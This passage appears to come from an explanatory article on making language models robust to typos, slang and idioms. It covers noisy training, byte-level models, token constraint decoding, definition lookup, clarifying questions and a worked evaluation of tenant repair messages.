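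Developers can instead train the model to handle noisy text. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) first measured how much different kinds of corruption change the tokens. With a tenth of the text corrupted, changing one character altered about 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while deleting a word altered 1.0 to 1.7. But the number of altered tokens doesn't fully measure the harm. For the same amount of change to the tokens, deleting a word shifted the model's representation of a sentence about three times as much as changing characters did, presumably because it also removed meaning.

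They then continued training several open models on noisy text. With a tenth of the characters replaced, the average shift in the models' next-token predictions fell from 0.30 to 0.17, on a scale from 0 (no change) to about 0.69. The training also helped with two simple tasks. At a noise rate of 30%, Qwen2.5-1.5B became 13% more accurate at sorting news stories by topic, and its accuracy on clean text rose from 67% to 68%. Qwen2.5-7B improved by 19% at judging whether film reviews were positive, with no loss on clean text.

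In both tasks, a single intact word such as "football" or "dreadful" can be enough to identify the answer, so the results don't show that the same training would let a model solve an arithmetic problem with one corrupted number.

Training on noise can also reduce accuracy on clean text. Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, trained Llama 3.2 3B on altered versions of HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible of four endings to a passage. Its average accuracy on altered text rose from 54.10% to 57.23%, but its accuracy on clean text fell from 73.76% to 71.90%. Accuracy barely changed on text with spaces between the letters (46.62% before and 46.59% after), and it fell from 69.12% to 64.10% on text in capitals. These results are disappointing, given that the training used the same kinds of alteration as the test.

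### Models that read bytes or characters

Computers store text in small units called bytes, and an unaccented English letter takes up one. A model that reads bytes receives "tired" and "t1red" as five-byte sequences that differ in one byte, so a typo can't split a word into unfamiliar tokens.

The clearest evidence that reading single characters helps comes from a small controlled comparison by Tao and colleagues, who trained four older models in the same way to judge how similar two sentences are. When a tenth of the characters were replaced, the model that reads single characters kept 70% of its score on clean text, while the three that read word pieces kept 49% to 55%. When the researchers deleted words instead, all four did about equally well. *TokSuite* (2025) found that tokenizers that keep whole words together tend to be more vulnerable to typos than those that use smaller pieces.

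*Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) reports a similar advantage for larger models that generate text. A byte-level model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 39.7% on HellaSwag passages in capitals, against 29.6% for a token-based Llama 3.2 that the researchers trained for comparison. Guessing would score 25%. But the ordinary Llama 3.2 3B, which reads tokens, scored 69.12% on text in capitals in Bao and colleagues' test. Using a larger model with far more training can evidently improve accuracy more than switching to bytes does.

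Training a byte-level model from nothing is expensive, so Bao and colleagues converted existing models. The converted models were no more robust overall. To compare them, the researchers used a score that allows for guessing:

robustness score = 100 × (accuracy on altered text − 25) / (accuracy on clean text − 25)

Llama 3.2 3B scored 59.68 before conversion, 59.06 when it read bytes but still wrote tokens, and 55.41 when it read and wrote bytes. For Qwen3 4B, the figures were 68.29, 65.83 and 53.38.

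One likely reason is that these models still group bytes into chunks, and the grouping component had learned to end a chunk just before each space, so extra or missing spaces disrupted the grouping. When the researchers penalised this behaviour, the gap between accuracy on clean and altered text shrank from 19.61 to 14.45 points, which they present as reduced sensitivity to noise. However, the gap shrank because accuracy fell more on clean text (from 72.90% to 58.50%) than on altered text (from 53.29% to 44.05%).

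The converted Llama learned more from noisy training than the original. Its accuracy on altered text rose to 58.97%, and its accuracy on clean text did not fall. Most of its lead over the token-based model came from spaced-out letters, where it reached 56.07%. The token-based model remained ahead on three of the five alterations, so the advantage of bytes depends on which alterations people actually type.

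*Bolmo* (2025) reports that a converted model with 7 billion parameters greatly outperformed its token-based original on tests of character understanding. Those tests measure a different skill from reading damaged text, since a model can count the letters in "tired" and still misread "t1r3d".

### Token constraint decoding

Some apparent misreadings are actually formatting errors in the answer. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Token Constraint Decoding Improves Robustness on Question Answering for Large Language Models* that an extra space after "Answer:" could sharply lower a small model's score on multiple-choice questions. Their remedy changes how a program picks the answer from the model's predictions, without changing the question or the model.

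At each step, a model gives every token a probability. The method takes a list of allowed tokens, such as A, B, C and D, and subtracts a penalty from all the others:

score of a token = (probability − penalty if the token isn't allowed) / temperature

It adds up these scores over the steps and picks the highest total. Suppose the extra space makes "The" the most likely next token at 0.5, with "B" at 0.3. A penalty of 0.4 lowers "The" to 0.1, so "B" now scores higher. With a penalty of 1, no forbidden token can score higher than an allowed one. The fixed temperature divides every score equally, so in this formula it never changes which total is highest.

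On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, noise cut Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 62.08% to 34.31%. Token constraint decoding, together with a prompt that listed the possible answers, brought it back to 56.09%. Gemma 3 1B fell from 42.99% to zero and recovered to just over 40%. On MMLU, Gemma's accuracy rose from zero to 39.02%.

A model that scores zero on CommonsenseQA is probably not giving its answer in the expected form, because a model that didn't understand the question at all could still score about 20% by guessing among the five options. Token constraint decoding is useful because it makes the model choose a letter, but there is no sign that it helps a model recover a misspelled word or learn what a slang term means. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that it also needs a list of possible answers in advance, so it can't help with translations, summaries or ordinary conversation.

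### Supplying a definition

One way to help a model interpret an unfamiliar expression is to supply its meaning. Definitions helped in the idiom tests. For slang, example posts helped, as did methods such as RESS that build a definition from those posts.

In those idiom tests, the researchers supplied correct definitions, but a system that looks up slang has to find the definition itself. The page it finds may give an older sense, a joke (anyone can write an entry on Urban Dictionary), or an AI-written guess. If other sites have copied that guess, several matching pages are no more reliable than one. Extra material can also distract a model, as retrieved documents sometimes did in the medical exam test.

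A sensible lookup would keep the original message, retrieve more than one definition with dates and real examples, and let the model reject them all if none fits. It should also treat the retrieved pages as untrusted text, because a dictionary entry can contain planted instructions.

A tester could measure the effect of unreliable dictionaries by giving a model the same slang message with no definition, a correct one, an outdated one and an invented one. The gain from the correct definition shows how much lookup can help, and the losses from the outdated and invented ones show how readily the model relies on a bad source. A model that accepts every definition would do well in a test that supplied only correct ones.

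### Asking what the writer meant

Sometimes a dictionary can't settle what a phrase means. In "Sorry I missed your call, I crashed out last night", "crashed out" could mean that the writer fell asleep or lost their temper, and only the writer knows which. A clarifying question is useful if the answer would change the model's response, as it would if the user wanted the message translated. It isn't needed if the user only wants to know whether the writer apologised, because the message is an apology under either meaning.

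A model may notice that text is unclear and still not ask about it. In the homework test, ChatGPT noticed the unreadable symbols but guessed at the problem instead of asking. Asking questions doesn't automatically correct a misreading either. Altered wording harmed diagnoses about as much when the model could question a simulated patient as when it couldn't, although its questions were about the illness, not the meaning of a phrase.

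A fair test needs clear messages as well as ambiguous ones, because a model that always asked for clarification would get full marks on the ambiguous ones while annoying users with unnecessary questions. The tester should count the necessary and unnecessary questions the model asks, and check whether it acts correctly on the reply. "Do you mean that you fell asleep?" should earn more credit than "Can you clarify?" because it shows the writer what is unclear.

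### A worked evaluation

Suppose a housing association wants a model to read tenants' messages and choose whether to send an emergency engineer, book a routine visit, ask a question or do nothing. One tenant writes, "The boiler has stopped working and we have no heating." Another reports the same fault as "boiler's cooked, it's baltic in here", using "baltic" as slang for freezing.

The association collects 200 such pairs, 40 for each of five kinds of wording: idioms, slang, local in-jokes, disguised spelling and roundabout sentences. Tenants supply the wording, since a model might write slang that nobody uses. Two people check that both versions in each pair describe the same fault and call for the same action.

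Half of the slang should be newer than the model's training cut-off. To test both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, it should have first appeared in July 2026 or later. The other half should be older slang that is about as easy to guess from context. The association tests models on the new slang with web search off and then on, and replaces that slang for each new model because the model may have learned the old set.

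The human baseline comes from two groups of readers, tenants who use this kind of language and the staff who currently answer the messages. No reader sees both versions of a pair, and readers may look things up only if the model is allowed to. Comparing the model's scores with the staff's shows whether it would be an improvement, and the tenants' scores show whether the messages are understandable at all.

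The model handles each message twice, in separate chats. In one, it chooses an action. In the other, it states what is broken and how urgent the problem is, and a person marks the facts without requiring any exact wording. Separate chats matter because writing out the meaning first could improve the action. Imagine these results:

| | Plain messages | Altered messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understood, right action | 180 | 130 |
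| Understood, wrong action | 12 | 14 |
| Misunderstood, right action | 4 | 26 |
| Misunderstood, wrong action | 4 | 30 |

Comprehension falls 24 points, from 96% to 72%, but correct actions fall only 14 points, from 92% to 78%. The model took the right action for 26 altered messages that it had misunderstood, so the association would underestimate the problem if it scored only actions. Perhaps the model books a routine visit whenever it is unsure, which is often right.

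When the model understood a message, it chose the right action 94% of the time for plain wording and 90% for altered wording. It therefore has difficulty mainly with understanding the messages. If the staff's comprehension falls by 7 points on the same messages, the model's falls by 17 points more than theirs.

The association can then try one remedy at a time on the messages the model misunderstood, first restoring normal spelling and then supplying a definition, to find out which one fixes each error. It also has to test each remedy on the 200 plain messages, in case the remedy causes new errors.

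With only 40 messages of each kind, a score of 72% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so a small difference between the scores for idioms and slang could easily be due to chance. The association should also count missed emergencies separately, and collect many more messages about them before letting the model act alone, because a missed gas leak could kill someone, while an unnecessary visit wastes an engineer's afternoon.
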